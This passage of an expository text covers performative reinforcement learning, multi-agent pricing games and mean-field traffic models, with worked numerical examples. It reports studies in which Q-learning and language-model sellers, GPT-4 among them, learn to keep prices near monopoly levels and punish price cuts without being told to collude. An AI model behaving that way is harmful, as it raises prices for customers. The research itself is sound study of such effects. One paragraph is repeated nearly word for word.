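where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. The distance to the stable policy then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. They also prove convergence when the developer takes only a small improvement step each time, and when the developer sees only a limited sample of what happens. The second proof requires the deployed policy to visit the states and actions that the next policy will need, because the developer can observe the changed environment only by running the current policy in it.

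The guarantee requires a very large λ. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, λ must be about two million. If no reward exceeds 1, the return is at most 10, while the penalty is at least about 2.5 million, so the guarantee applies to an agent whose objective is almost entirely to spread its visits. Mandal and colleagues also prove that a suitable λ gives a nearly stable policy for the original rewards, but the error term grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶ and is negligible only when the environment hardly responds to the policy.

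Their simulations suggest that the theorem's conditions are far stricter than necessary. In a small grid world, a learning agent steers a shared vehicle, and other agents can override its moves but incur a penalty for doing so. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, retraining settled when the others adjusted smoothly, but not when they switched sharply between overriding and not overriding. It also failed to settle when λ was too small. So curvature and smooth responses matter in practice as well as in the proof, but the theorem's constants don't show how much of either a developer needs. In 2024, Mandal and Radanović removed another limitation by describing states through a list of features, so the number of samples needed depends on the length of the list and not on the number of states.

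### Slow responses and outside drift

The models discussed so far assume that everyone adapts fully between one deployment and the next. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the environment depend on both the current policy and the environment's state in the previous round. They define stability with respect to the limit that the environment approaches if the developer keeps the same policy.

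Suppose the attention of the marketing agent's customers moves only halfway towards its eventual level each month. An agent that keeps sending 6 messages earns 18 in the first month, then 9, 4.5 and 2.25 in the next three. A trial that ended after one month would measure half the predicted 36, even though the policy's monthly earnings will eventually fall to almost nothing.

Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules: retraining every round, waiting several rounds and using only the latest data, and waiting but combining data from all the rounds since the last retraining, with more weight on recent ones. In their theory, waiting reduces the number of retrainings and lets convergence hold under weaker conditions if the environment depends much more on its own past than on the policy. Combining rounds reduces the data needed from each. They tested the schedules in a version of the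 grid world where the other agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new policy each round. The combined schedule settled fastest in both cases, even though it retrained less often than the every-round schedule. They measured settling by the distance to each run's own final policies, so the result is about speed, not how much reward the agent earned.

Waiting longer to retrain can make the agent's behavior less stable. With b = 3, if the developer lets customers adapt completely before each retraining, the agent swings endlessly between 0 and 6 messages. If customers move only halfway each month and the developer retrains monthly, their slower response damps the swings, and the agent sends 6, 1.5, 2.6 and 2.3 messages, converging to 2.4.

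Data that do not respond to the agent have a similar effect. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, a share w of the data comes from outside sources and the rest responds to the agent. The factor by which retraining shrinks errors becomes (1 − w)εβ/μ, so the marketing agent's condition for convergence loosens from b < 2 to b < 2/(1 − w). If half the customers do not respond, retraining converges for any b below 4.

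But outside drift also moves the stable point. With b = 1 and half the customers unresponsive at m = 12, the stable choice is 4.8 messages. If those customers' attention falls to 8 for unrelated reasons, the stable choice falls to 4. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a constant times the initial error plus the total distance the stable point travels. They also used data on 30,000 people to simulate loan applicants who adjust their features to get a better credit score. A larger outside share made retraining perform worse when the outside part jumped at random, and better when it stayed fixed.

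### Searching for the optimum

To find the optimum, the developer needs the part of the slope that comes from the policy's effect on the data. One way to estimate it is to deploy two slightly different policies and compare what they earn after the environment has reacted to each. At the stable point x = 4, sending 3.9 messages would earn 16.38 and sending 4.1 would earn 15.58. The slope is therefore −4, so the developer should reduce x, although nothing in the data collected at x = 4 indicates this.

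*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and Huang, turns this into an algorithm for agents that act over many steps. The algorithm perturbs the policy in many random directions, evaluates each perturbed policy in the environment it would produce, and moves the policy toward the perturbations that scored higher. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, which no earlier method for performative reinforcement learning had done. In a simulation, it earned more reward than repeated retraining, with or without the penalty term.

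The proof again relies on regularisation strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Under that condition, every policy where the full slope is zero is optimal, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a poor one. It finds the optimum of the regularised objective, which also rewards the agent for acting at random.

The number of evaluations needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. In the real world, each evaluation requires releasing a policy and waiting for people to adapt. In a simulator, it takes only computing time, but someone must first program how people respond.

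Lee and Zrnic suggest giving two versions of a model to two halves of the population simultaneously. This saves time and removes the effect of outside drift, which affects both halves. It works for the marketing agent if customers react only to the messages they receive themselves. It would fail on the two roads, because each half of the drivers experiences congestion that both halves create.

### A bound on the gap between the two scores

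A developer may only want to know how wrong the fixed-environment score could be. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in any state, releasing π changes its expected reward by at most Δ and shifts at most a share q of the probability to different next states.

Imagine the same policy running in the old and the new environment, both times from the same state. At each step the two runs can be coupled so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − q. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − q)ᵗ. While they are together their rewards differ by at most Δ, and after they separate the rewards can differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − Δ)(1 − q)ᵗ. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up all the steps gives

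| J(π; P, R) − J(π; P_π, R_π) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − Δ)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives this formula for any two decision processes. The formula improves on the simulation lemma, a bound from 2002 that in the same notation is Δ/(1 − γ) + γq/(1 − γ)². The older bound is accurate for very small changes, but it is calculated as if runs could keep separating after they have already separated.

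The agent's *horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to it, is 1/(1 − γ). This is also the highest possible return. The table shows both bounds when Δ and q are each 0.01.

| Horizon in steps | Highest possible return | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | The latter as a share of the highest return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
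| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 91% |

A 1% change in the environment can thus make a long-horizon score almost meaningless. The gap grows with the horizon because of changes in the transitions. If only the rewards change, the gap is at most 1% of the highest return at any horizon. For a task with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, the same argument bounds the gap by HΔ + qH(H − 1)/2, where the transition term grows with the square of H.

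Lobel and Parr use a two-state process to show that no smaller bound is possible in general. In the old environment, the agent stays in the first state and earns 1 at every step. In the new one, it earns 1 − Δ per step in the first state, and at each step it moves with probability q to a second state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. A web agent would be in this position if sites that used to admit it began to ban it permanently on one visit in a hundred.

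Most changes do less damage, because people can recover from them or they affect situations the agent seldom meets. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the change in transitions over the states and actions the policy visits. If other drivers change their behaviour only at a junction the car never uses, the score stays the same.

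If G limits the gap for every candidate policy, the bound also helps compare them. A policy that beats another by more than 2G on a fixed test also has the higher deployment score, because its score can fall by at most G and the other's can rise by at most G. For the same reason, the policy with the best test score falls short of the best deployment score by at most 2G. But a log from before the release does not contain Δ or q, which both depend on the adoption share.

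### Who responds, and why

The framework takes the response map D, or P_π and R_π, as given. Kim and Perdomo write in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) that the choice of a decision rule may change the distribution of people and outcomes "essentially arbitrarily". *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts models of agents who pursue their own goals with performative prediction, which assumes that the response is smooth and leaves out what the responders want. Mandal and colleagues also do not treat the environment as a rational agent, although the other agents in their grid world have goals.

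This generality is useful because the same theorem covers tired customers, a boycott and a change in the law, but it also makes the response harder to estimate. Suppose the marketing firm has observed m = 12 when it sends 0 messages and m = 6 when it sends 6. Gradual fatigue, with m = 12 − x, fits both observations, and so does the spam filter that starts above 4 messages. The firm should send 3 messages if the cause is fatigue and 4 if it is the filter. Sending 4 earns 32 if there is a filter and 16 if there is fatigue. The firm could find out which explanation is right by running more trials or by checking whether the customers have a spam filter.

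A response map estimated from past deployments can also go out of date, for the reasons Lucas gave. D(x) depends only on the current model, but customers who notice that the agent sends fewer messages after they ignore it may start ignoring messages on purpose, which is a response to the retraining procedure. The map also depends on how much influence the firm has over its customers, which researchers call performative power, and on who else is in the market. If a second firm released the same agent and customers reacted to the total number of messages, m would be 12 − 2x when both send x. Then b would be 2, and the two agents, each retrained on the effects of both, would keep alternating between 0 and 6 messages.

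## Several learning agents: games and adapting opponents

With a second firm in the market, a response map such as m = 12 − x is no longer enough, because the attention left for one agent's messages depends on what the other agent has learned to do. A *Markov game* models each agent as a separate decision-maker. It has states, like a Markov decision process, but all the agents choose actions in each state, the next state depends on their combined actions, and each agent receives its own reward.

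Let u be the tested agent's action, v the list of everyone else's actions, and π₋(v | s) the probability that the others choose v in state s. The tested agent then faces the transition probabilities

P̃(s′ | s, u) = Σᵥ π₋(v | s) · P(s′ | s, u, v)

and a reward R̃(s, u) averaged with the same weights. P stays fixed, but P̃ shifts whenever the others learn, because learning changes the weights π₋.

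For example, suppose two shops sell the same product to ten customers a day. Each shop has one loyal customer. The other eight buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A high price earns 7 on each sale, a medium price 5 and a low price 3. One shop's daily profit is then:

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges medium | Rival charges low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
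| High | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Low | 27 | 27 | 15 |

If the rival charges the high price nine days in ten and the low price on the tenth, a medium price earns 41 a day on average. If the rival learns to charge the low price nine days in ten and the high price on the tenth, the same medium price earns an average of 9 a day, although the customers and the table haven't changed.

An *independent learner* ignores this and updates its policy as if P̃ and R̃ were fixed. A common example is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, u) of the total discounted reward from taking action u in state s. After each step it moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

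Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the next actions u′, and α is the learning rate. In a fixed environment, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain why convergence isn't guaranteed when the rivals are learning too. An entry that was right a thousand steps ago may be wrong now because the rivals have changed their behavior, and each learner's experiments add noise to the others' data. Researchers therefore have to run the learners, then check whether their behavior settled and whether each learned a best response to the others.

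### Frozen, best-responding and unfamiliar rivals

Suppose the rival currently charges the high price, and a developer wants to know which of the three prices the shop's agent should charge. The answer depends on which rivals the developer tests against. The last two columns below use populations of rivals that the agent did not meet in training. In one, 50% charge the high price, 30% the medium and 20% the low. In the other, 20% charge the high price, 20% the medium and 60% the low.

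| Agent's price | Rival frozen at high | Rival best-responds | Mostly high-priced population | Mostly low-priced population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 35 | 7 | 21 | 12.6 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 31 | 17 |
| Low | 27 | 15 | 24.6 | 19.8 |

In this game, the best-response test exactly reverses the ranking of prices against the frozen rival. The medium price goes from best to worst when the rival adapts, because the rival's best response to it is the low price, which takes all eight customers who compare prices.

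A frozen rival is easy to test against and gives repeatable scores, and it is realistic if the other shop revises its prices once a year. A best-responding rival shows how well a policy performs when others have had time to study it, but real competitors may never find their best response. Testing against a population of rivals avoids both extremes, but the two populations here lead to different recommended prices, so the result depends on how well the evaluator guesses which rivals the agent will meet.

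*Exploitability* measures how far a group of policies is from equilibrium. For agent i it is

eᵢ = max J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where J is agent i's expected return, π₋ᵢ stands for the others' policies, and the maximum is over every policy πᵢ′ that agent i could switch to. Adding eᵢ over all the agents gives a total that researchers call NashConv. If the agent charges the medium price and the rival the high one, the agent's own exploitability is zero, since no other price earns more than 45. But the rival earns 7 and could earn 27 with the low price, so NashConv is 20. A developer who checked only the agent would not see that the rival has a strong reason to change.

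Low exploitability, like performative stability, does not imply a high score. Exploitability is zero for both shops when they both charge the low price, but each earns only 15. Each earns 35 when both charge the high price, even though either could gain 10 more by undercutting the other.

### Several equilibria, several deployment scores

The shops meet every day, so they can react to each other's past prices. Suppose both follow the rule "charge the high price until somebody charges less, then charge the low price forever". Each earns 35 a day. A shop that breaks the rule earns 45 once and 15 a day from then on, so obeying it is at least as good if

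35 ≥ 45(1 − γ) + 15γ

which holds when the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. The high price is then an equilibrium, even though a calculation for a single day shows a gain of 10 from undercutting. Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, and there are others in between.

The rule's deployment score therefore depends on the other shop. The rule earns 35 a day against a copy of itself, but against a shop that always charges the low price it earns 7 on the first day and 15 a day afterwards. To give a single score, an evaluator has to specify how the other shop learns, how it starts and how long the two have been competing. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the timing, scale and interface of a release may determine which equilibrium a society ends up in, and that leaving a bad one may be difficult or impossible.

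Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, make the same distinction for pricing. The theory of repeated games shows which outcomes can last, but the learning rule determines which one the sellers reach. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. One of the algorithms, UCB, favours actions whose value is still uncertain. After ten million periods, the price was near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in five of the seven with it. Two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's visible price to calculate what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own results took a median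 of 600,000.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether pricing algorithms reach high prices by themselves. Two Q-learning sellers choose among 15 prices in each period, and each sees only the prices that both charged in the period before. Neither receives any information about demand or any instruction to cooperate. With a cost of 1 per unit, seller 1's share of the customers is

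q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / ( e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 )

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92.

There are 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 actions, so each table has 3,375 entries. The sellers begin by choosing at random and experiment less and less as time passes. A session ends when neither seller's preferred action has changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They measured the results by the *profit gain*

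Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per seller at the end, πᴺ the profit in the one-period equilibrium, and πᴹ the monopoly profit. For the two shops above, Δ would be 0 at a profit of 15 and 1 at a profit of 35.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues calculated how much more each seller could have earned by responding optimally to the other's final policy. In the setting they examined most closely, both sellers played exact best responses in about half of the sessions, and on average a seller earned only 0.2% less than it could have.

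They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price from a typical 1.78 to about 1.54, and both returned to their old prices over roughly five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. The rival's policy was frozen during this test, but the rival still punished the cut because its policy makes today's price depend on yesterday's. In a log of past prices, the rival's price would have stayed at 1.78 and the cut would have looked profitable. When the designers gave future profits little weight (γ = 0.35), Δ fell to 16%, of which the coarse price grid alone could explain about 12 points. Removing the sellers' memory of past prices had a similar effect, so the sellers do learn to compete when punishment is impossible or pointless.

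Adding sellers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random entry and exit by a competitor weakened the effect most, with Δ falling below 60% and a sizable fraction of price cuts becoming profitable.

The strongest objections concern time and coordination. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to a firm. Both competitors must also commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. The paper suggests that coordinating this way would need an explicit cartel agreement.

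Both competitors must also commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and start time, even though the first alternative pricing rule already outperforms it. The paper suggests that this would need an explicit cartel agreement.

The time objection is partly right. The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of periods or more to converge, which means several years even if prices change every few minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. But when they tested the simulation idea by pairing trained sellers with new partners that had trained elsewhere, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which can still mean tens of thousands of price changes. A seller's score with a familiar partner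 is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in its first weeks with a new one.

The low exploitability figure applies only after learning has ended, so it does not refute the claim that other pricing rules do better. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers earned more than slow learners by undercutting them while the slow learners were still experimenting. Researchers also disagree about what causes the high prices. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite work suggesting that algorithms collude because they explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more lowers prices. But in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain tended to be largest when the algorithms explored extensively.

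### Language-model sellers

A seller can use a language model as it comes, without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same market. In each of 300 periods, the model received prices and its own firm's sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

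Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-period equilibrium, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and Δ, calculated from the reported profits, was about 0.55. A firm could therefore change its prices substantially by adding a harmless-looking sentence to the instructions.

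To test whether the models' written reasoning affected their prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier period and replaced the model's plan with either a warning about price wars or a plan to undercut. The warnings raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and the plans to undercut lowered them by about the same amount. This is evidence that reasoning about price wars helps keep prices up, though the intervention also erased the model's other notes. The evidence that these sellers punish price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learning sellers. With the first instructions, a seller's price was about 10 cents lower for each dollar that its competitor's previous price was lower, and with the second it was only 2 cents lower. These are correlations in ordinary play, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and observed the reaction.

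When a firm with the profit-focused prompt competed against one whose prompt mentioned undercutting, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more. Two firms that both use the profit-focused prompt do better than two that both use the other, so the ranking of the prompts depends on the opponent, as it did for the shops' prices.

The results held when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality. In 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new model, GPT-5.2, using the first instructions. Prices stayed high, averaging 1.79, but the average profit corresponds to a Δ of 0.43, well short of monopoly profit. They acknowledge that the market is simple and that they studied only one length of play.

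Identical sellers may be the least realistic part of the design. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on the competitor's prices | 7% |
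| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| Patient language model and frozen Q-learning seller | 2% |
| Patient language model and adaptive Q-learning seller | 8% |

Differences in patience or data cut the price rise by half or more, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The increase with three sellers shows that competition does not steadily weaken the effect. In the last two rows, prices were higher with a learning opponent than with a frozen one, although neither pair sustained collusion within 1,000 periods.

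Keppo and colleagues found that two short-sighted sellers priced competitively, but Fish and colleagues saw almost no change when they told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The models and wording differ, so telling a seller to discount the future is not a dependable way to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues also cite research on real petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing raised margins only if all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that similar sellers coordinate more easily, and it means a trial at a single station would not have shown the effect.

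The same model can lead to different outcomes depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements. In the first, a seller read the raw price history and set a price every period. In the second, a seller received summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods. When both firms used the first arrangement, prices stayed high, even though all customers bought from the cheaper firm. When both used the second, prices moved towards cost because failed attempts at a high price shifted the probabilities toward lower prices. Some pairs with one seller of each kind never settled. One seller kept returning to a high price, the other learned to stay just below it, and the first sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers back. An evaluator could report the average profit over such a cycle, but not the profit at an equilibrium.

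### When one more model becomes available

A new agent can change a market before anyone uses the agent, because the option of using it affects what other participants do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, using records of about 80,000 games between 13 language models. The models divided a sum of money, bargained over a sale, or tried to persuade a buyer.

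The researchers used these records to build a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them. The payoffs are the two models' average results under a given set of rules, which might specify, for example, whether the models may exchange messages or how many rounds they have. A regulator compares the equilibria under each set of rules and picks the set that gives the fairest or most efficient outcome.

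In one example, Alice and Bob choose among four models, and the fairest rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Then a fifth model appears, which Alice would use under the old rules, lowering fairness to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990 and the new model's adoption share is zero. Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46, so the new model's release has moved money from Bob to Alice even though neither uses it.

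Shapira and colleagues repeated the comparison for every possible set of available models and every model that could join it, which gave 53,079 releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's two aims. The regulator's old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases. Among releases that helped one person and hurt the other, up to about three in ten did so through a model that nobody ended up using, as in the example. Such releases were more common when the regulator could ban one model. In the games about dividing money, with fairness as the aim, their share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, because a release could now change both the rules and the choice of model to ban.

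These percentages measure how often the best rules change, but not how much the change matters. In the example, keeping the old rules would have lowered fairness by only 0.014 compared with switching. The regulator also knows every payoff in advance, and the models do not learn from one game to the next. When a game has several equilibria, Shapira and colleagues average the payoffs over all those their software returns. Real traders already in one of those equilibria could gain or lose a different amount from the same release.

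## Large populations: mean-field games

A model can track each seller in a market with only a few, but a city has hundreds of thousands of drivers. The number of combinations of their positions grows exponentially with the number of drivers, so nobody can compute an equilibrium by tracking each one. A *mean-field game* avoids this by assuming that a driver cares how many cars are on each road but not whose cars they are. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced these games in 2006 and 2007, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines did so independently.

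The *mean field* μ is the distribution of the whole population over states at each time step. (It has nothing to do with the constant μ that measured curvature in the retraining theorem.) The model follows one *representative agent*. In state s at time t, it takes action u, earns R(s, u, μₜ) and moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, u, μₜ). Its expected total reward is

J(π, μ) = E[ R(s₀, u₀, μ₀) + R(s₁, u₁, μ₁) + … ]

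If everybody uses the same policy π, the population moves according to

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) π(u | s) P(s′ | s, u, μₜ)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions u. Let μ^π stand for the sequence of distributions that this produces from a given start. A policy π\* and a mean field μ\* form an equilibrium if they meet two conditions, which Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, call agent rationality and population consistency:

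- π\* is a best response to μ\*, so J(π\*, μ\*) ≥ J(π, μ\*) for every policy π
- μ\* = μ^π\*, so the population behaves as the policy assumes

Here μ is the share of drivers on each of the two roads. At an even split, both trips take 60 minutes and no driver gains by switching. The policy "toss a coin" produces that split, so it is an equilibrium.

### The lone adopter and full adoption

In an infinite population, one agent's change of policy does not change the population μ. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger et al., 2026) points out that an agent facing a fixed population therefore has an ordinary single-agent problem. The fixed-environment score J(π, μ) is exactly right if only one agent adopts π. If every agent adopts π, the population becomes μ^π and the score becomes J(π, μ^π). For the policy "take B", the first score is −52 and the second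 is −100.

The exploitability of a policy that everybody uses is

max J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π)

with the maximum over every policy π′. If everyone takes B, a single driver who switches to the empty road A needs 20 minutes instead of 100, so the exploitability is 80 minutes. This is also a fixed-environment calculation, but the environment is the one that full adoption produces. A developer with a simulator that accepts any μ could run both tests.

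Let μ⁽ᵃ⁾ be the mean field when a share a of the population adopts π and the rest do not. As a rises from 0 to 1, the score J(π, μ⁽ᵃ⁾) goes from the lone-adopter score to the full-adoption score. In the two-road example, this change is linear. A trial with 1% of drivers would measure 52.48 minutes on B, which would appear to confirm the log.

If the curve is not straight, extrapolating from a small trial can fail badly. Suppose road B slowed only when it carried more than 70% of the traffic. Trials with up to half the drivers would then show no loss.

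According to Makkar and colleagues, the dominant practice in advertising auctions, traffic routing and recommendation systems is to optimise each agent's policy as if the other agents were part of a fixed environment. In effect, this measures only the left end of the curve. Existing logs may not help measure the rest, because they record rewards only for the population distributions that past policies produced.

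Makkar and colleagues try to learn more from such logs by finding a short summary of the population that determines everyone's rewards. They tested this on a simulated delivery network with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each pair. A full description of the population requires a number for each of the 400 combinations, but delays depend only on the traffic on 56 links. A model that learned such a summary predicted rewards better, and led to policies closer to equilibrium, than models of the same size that did not fully use this structure. Such a model can estimate delays for a new mixture of routes if the log includes similar loads on the individual links, but the log contains no evidence about a link carrying ten times its usual load.

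Even with live data about the population, an agent still needs a forecast. Makkar and colleagues prove that the value of an action can differ between two populations that look identical now, because they may diverge later. For example, two cities can have the same traffic at seven, but setting out on a long trip then is a worse choice in the city where everyone leaves home at half past seven.

### Finding an equilibrium

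An equilibrium is a fixed point of a two-step map. The first step finds a best response to a mean field, and the second finds the mean field that results when everyone uses that response. *Fixed-point iteration* repeats these two steps. In the two-road example, it alternates forever between sending everyone to B and sending everyone to A. The same thing happens when a developer retests the routing agent on each new log.

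*Fictitious play* computes the best response to the average of all distributions so far. *Online mirror descent* keeps a running total of each action's value. In each round, it adds the value the action would have had, divided by a constant τ. It then converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax, so actions with higher totals become more probable. The table shows the share of drivers on B under each method, starting from yesterday's log and with τ = 80. For fictitious play, it shows the running average.

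| Round | Fixed-point iteration | Fictitious play | Online mirror descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 0% | 48% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 57% | 50% |

Mirror descent works well here because its steps are small. With τ = 10, it too would swing between nearly empty and nearly full roads.

In fictitious play, only the average approaches an even split, while each round's best response still sends every driver down one road. The developer therefore has to release a mixture of all the past policies, which takes a lot of memory if each one is a neural network. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, avoid storing them all by training one network to imitate the mixture. They also built a neural-network version of mirror descent,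 which converged faster in every game they tested.

Fixed-point iteration converges if the two-step map is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two distributions closer together by at least a constant factor. The equilibrium is then also unique. This resembles the condition for repeated retraining to converge, and it is just as demanding. Suppose drivers choose B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−L(T_A − T_B)))

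where T_A and T_B are the two travel times in minutes and L measures how sensitive drivers are to the difference. The map is a contraction only if L is below 1/40. At that limit, a saving of 16 minutes attracts just 60% of drivers to the quicker road. An agent that reliably picks the quicker road is far too sensitive.

The second common condition, *Lasry–Lions monotonicity*, allows sharp responses. When the other agents affect a reward only through a term R(s, μ), it requires that for any two distributions μ and μ′

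Σ [R(s, μ) − R(s, μ′)] [μ(s) − μ′(s)] ≤ 0

with the sum over all states. Roughly, a place must become less rewarding as it becomes more crowded. On the two roads the sum is −160(x − x′)², where x and x′ are the shares on B, so the condition holds. When the inequality is strict, and under some further assumptions about smoothness, the equilibrium is unique and fictitious play converges to it.

Monotonicity fails when people want to be where others are. If two messaging services each become more useful as more people use them, the equilibria include everyone using the first, everyone using the second, and an even split. The full-adoption score of an agent that recommends a service then depends on how users were initially divided between the two.

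In practice, agents learn only approximate best responses. Elie and colleagues show how these errors accumulate in fictitious play. They also show that if average exploitability is at most ε², at least a fraction 1 − ε of the population could gain no more than ε by changing policy. For example, if average exploitability is 0.01, at least 90% of agents could gain no more than 0.1.

A developer may not need to observe the population. *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games* (Zhang, Chen and Di, 2024) relies on the fact that when everyone follows the same policy, the places one agent visits are a sample from μ^π. The agent keeps a running estimate of the population from its own movements and learns from the rewards it would earn in that population. The paper proves convergence when the two-step map is a contraction. But the method needs a way to compute rewards for a population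 that doesn't exist yet, and the paper's model assumes that crowding affects only rewards. If congestion also changes where a car ends up, the places one car visits on today's roads won't be a sample of where cars would be if they all followed its policy.

### One planner for everybody

In a mean-field game, each agent takes μ as given. In *mean-field control*, a planner chooses one policy for everyone and maximises J(π, μ^π), which includes the policy's effect on the population. At full adoption, the game's equilibrium policy is performatively stable, and the planner's policy is performatively optimal.

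With the two roads, an even split happens to be both the equilibrium and the split with the lowest average time. The equilibrium and the best split differ if a long ring road that always takes 100 minutes replaces road B. Road A still takes 20 + 80x minutes when a share x of drivers use it. It is quicker than the ring road until everybody uses it, so in equilibrium everybody does, and the trip takes 100 minutes. A planner would send half of the drivers round the ring. They would still need 100 minutes, but the others would need 60, for an average of 80. The ratio of the equilibrium average to the planner's average, here 1.25, is the *price of anarchy*.

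If the planner assigns roads by tossing a coin for each driver, every driver expects to spend 80 minutes. A driver who ignores the coin and always takes A spends 60. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, call this saving of 20 minutes the *price of instability*. They also study what happens when a share p of the population deserts the planner. In the ring-road example, the results are:

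| Share of deserters p | Deserters' trip | Average trip for those who obey | Average over everybody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 1/4 | 70 | 85 | 81.25 |
| 1/2 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Close to 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deserters do better than those who obey whenever the share of deserters is below 1. In a city that followed the planner, a benchmark comparing "always take A" with the planner's policy would favour the selfish agent by 20 minutes, although the average trip would be 20 minutes longer if everyone used it. A small price of instability does not rule out such a loss because, as Carmona and colleagues note, it can be close to zero while the price of anarchy is arbitrarily large. Hardly anyone then has a reason to desert at first, but if people gradually do so, everyone may end up much worse off.

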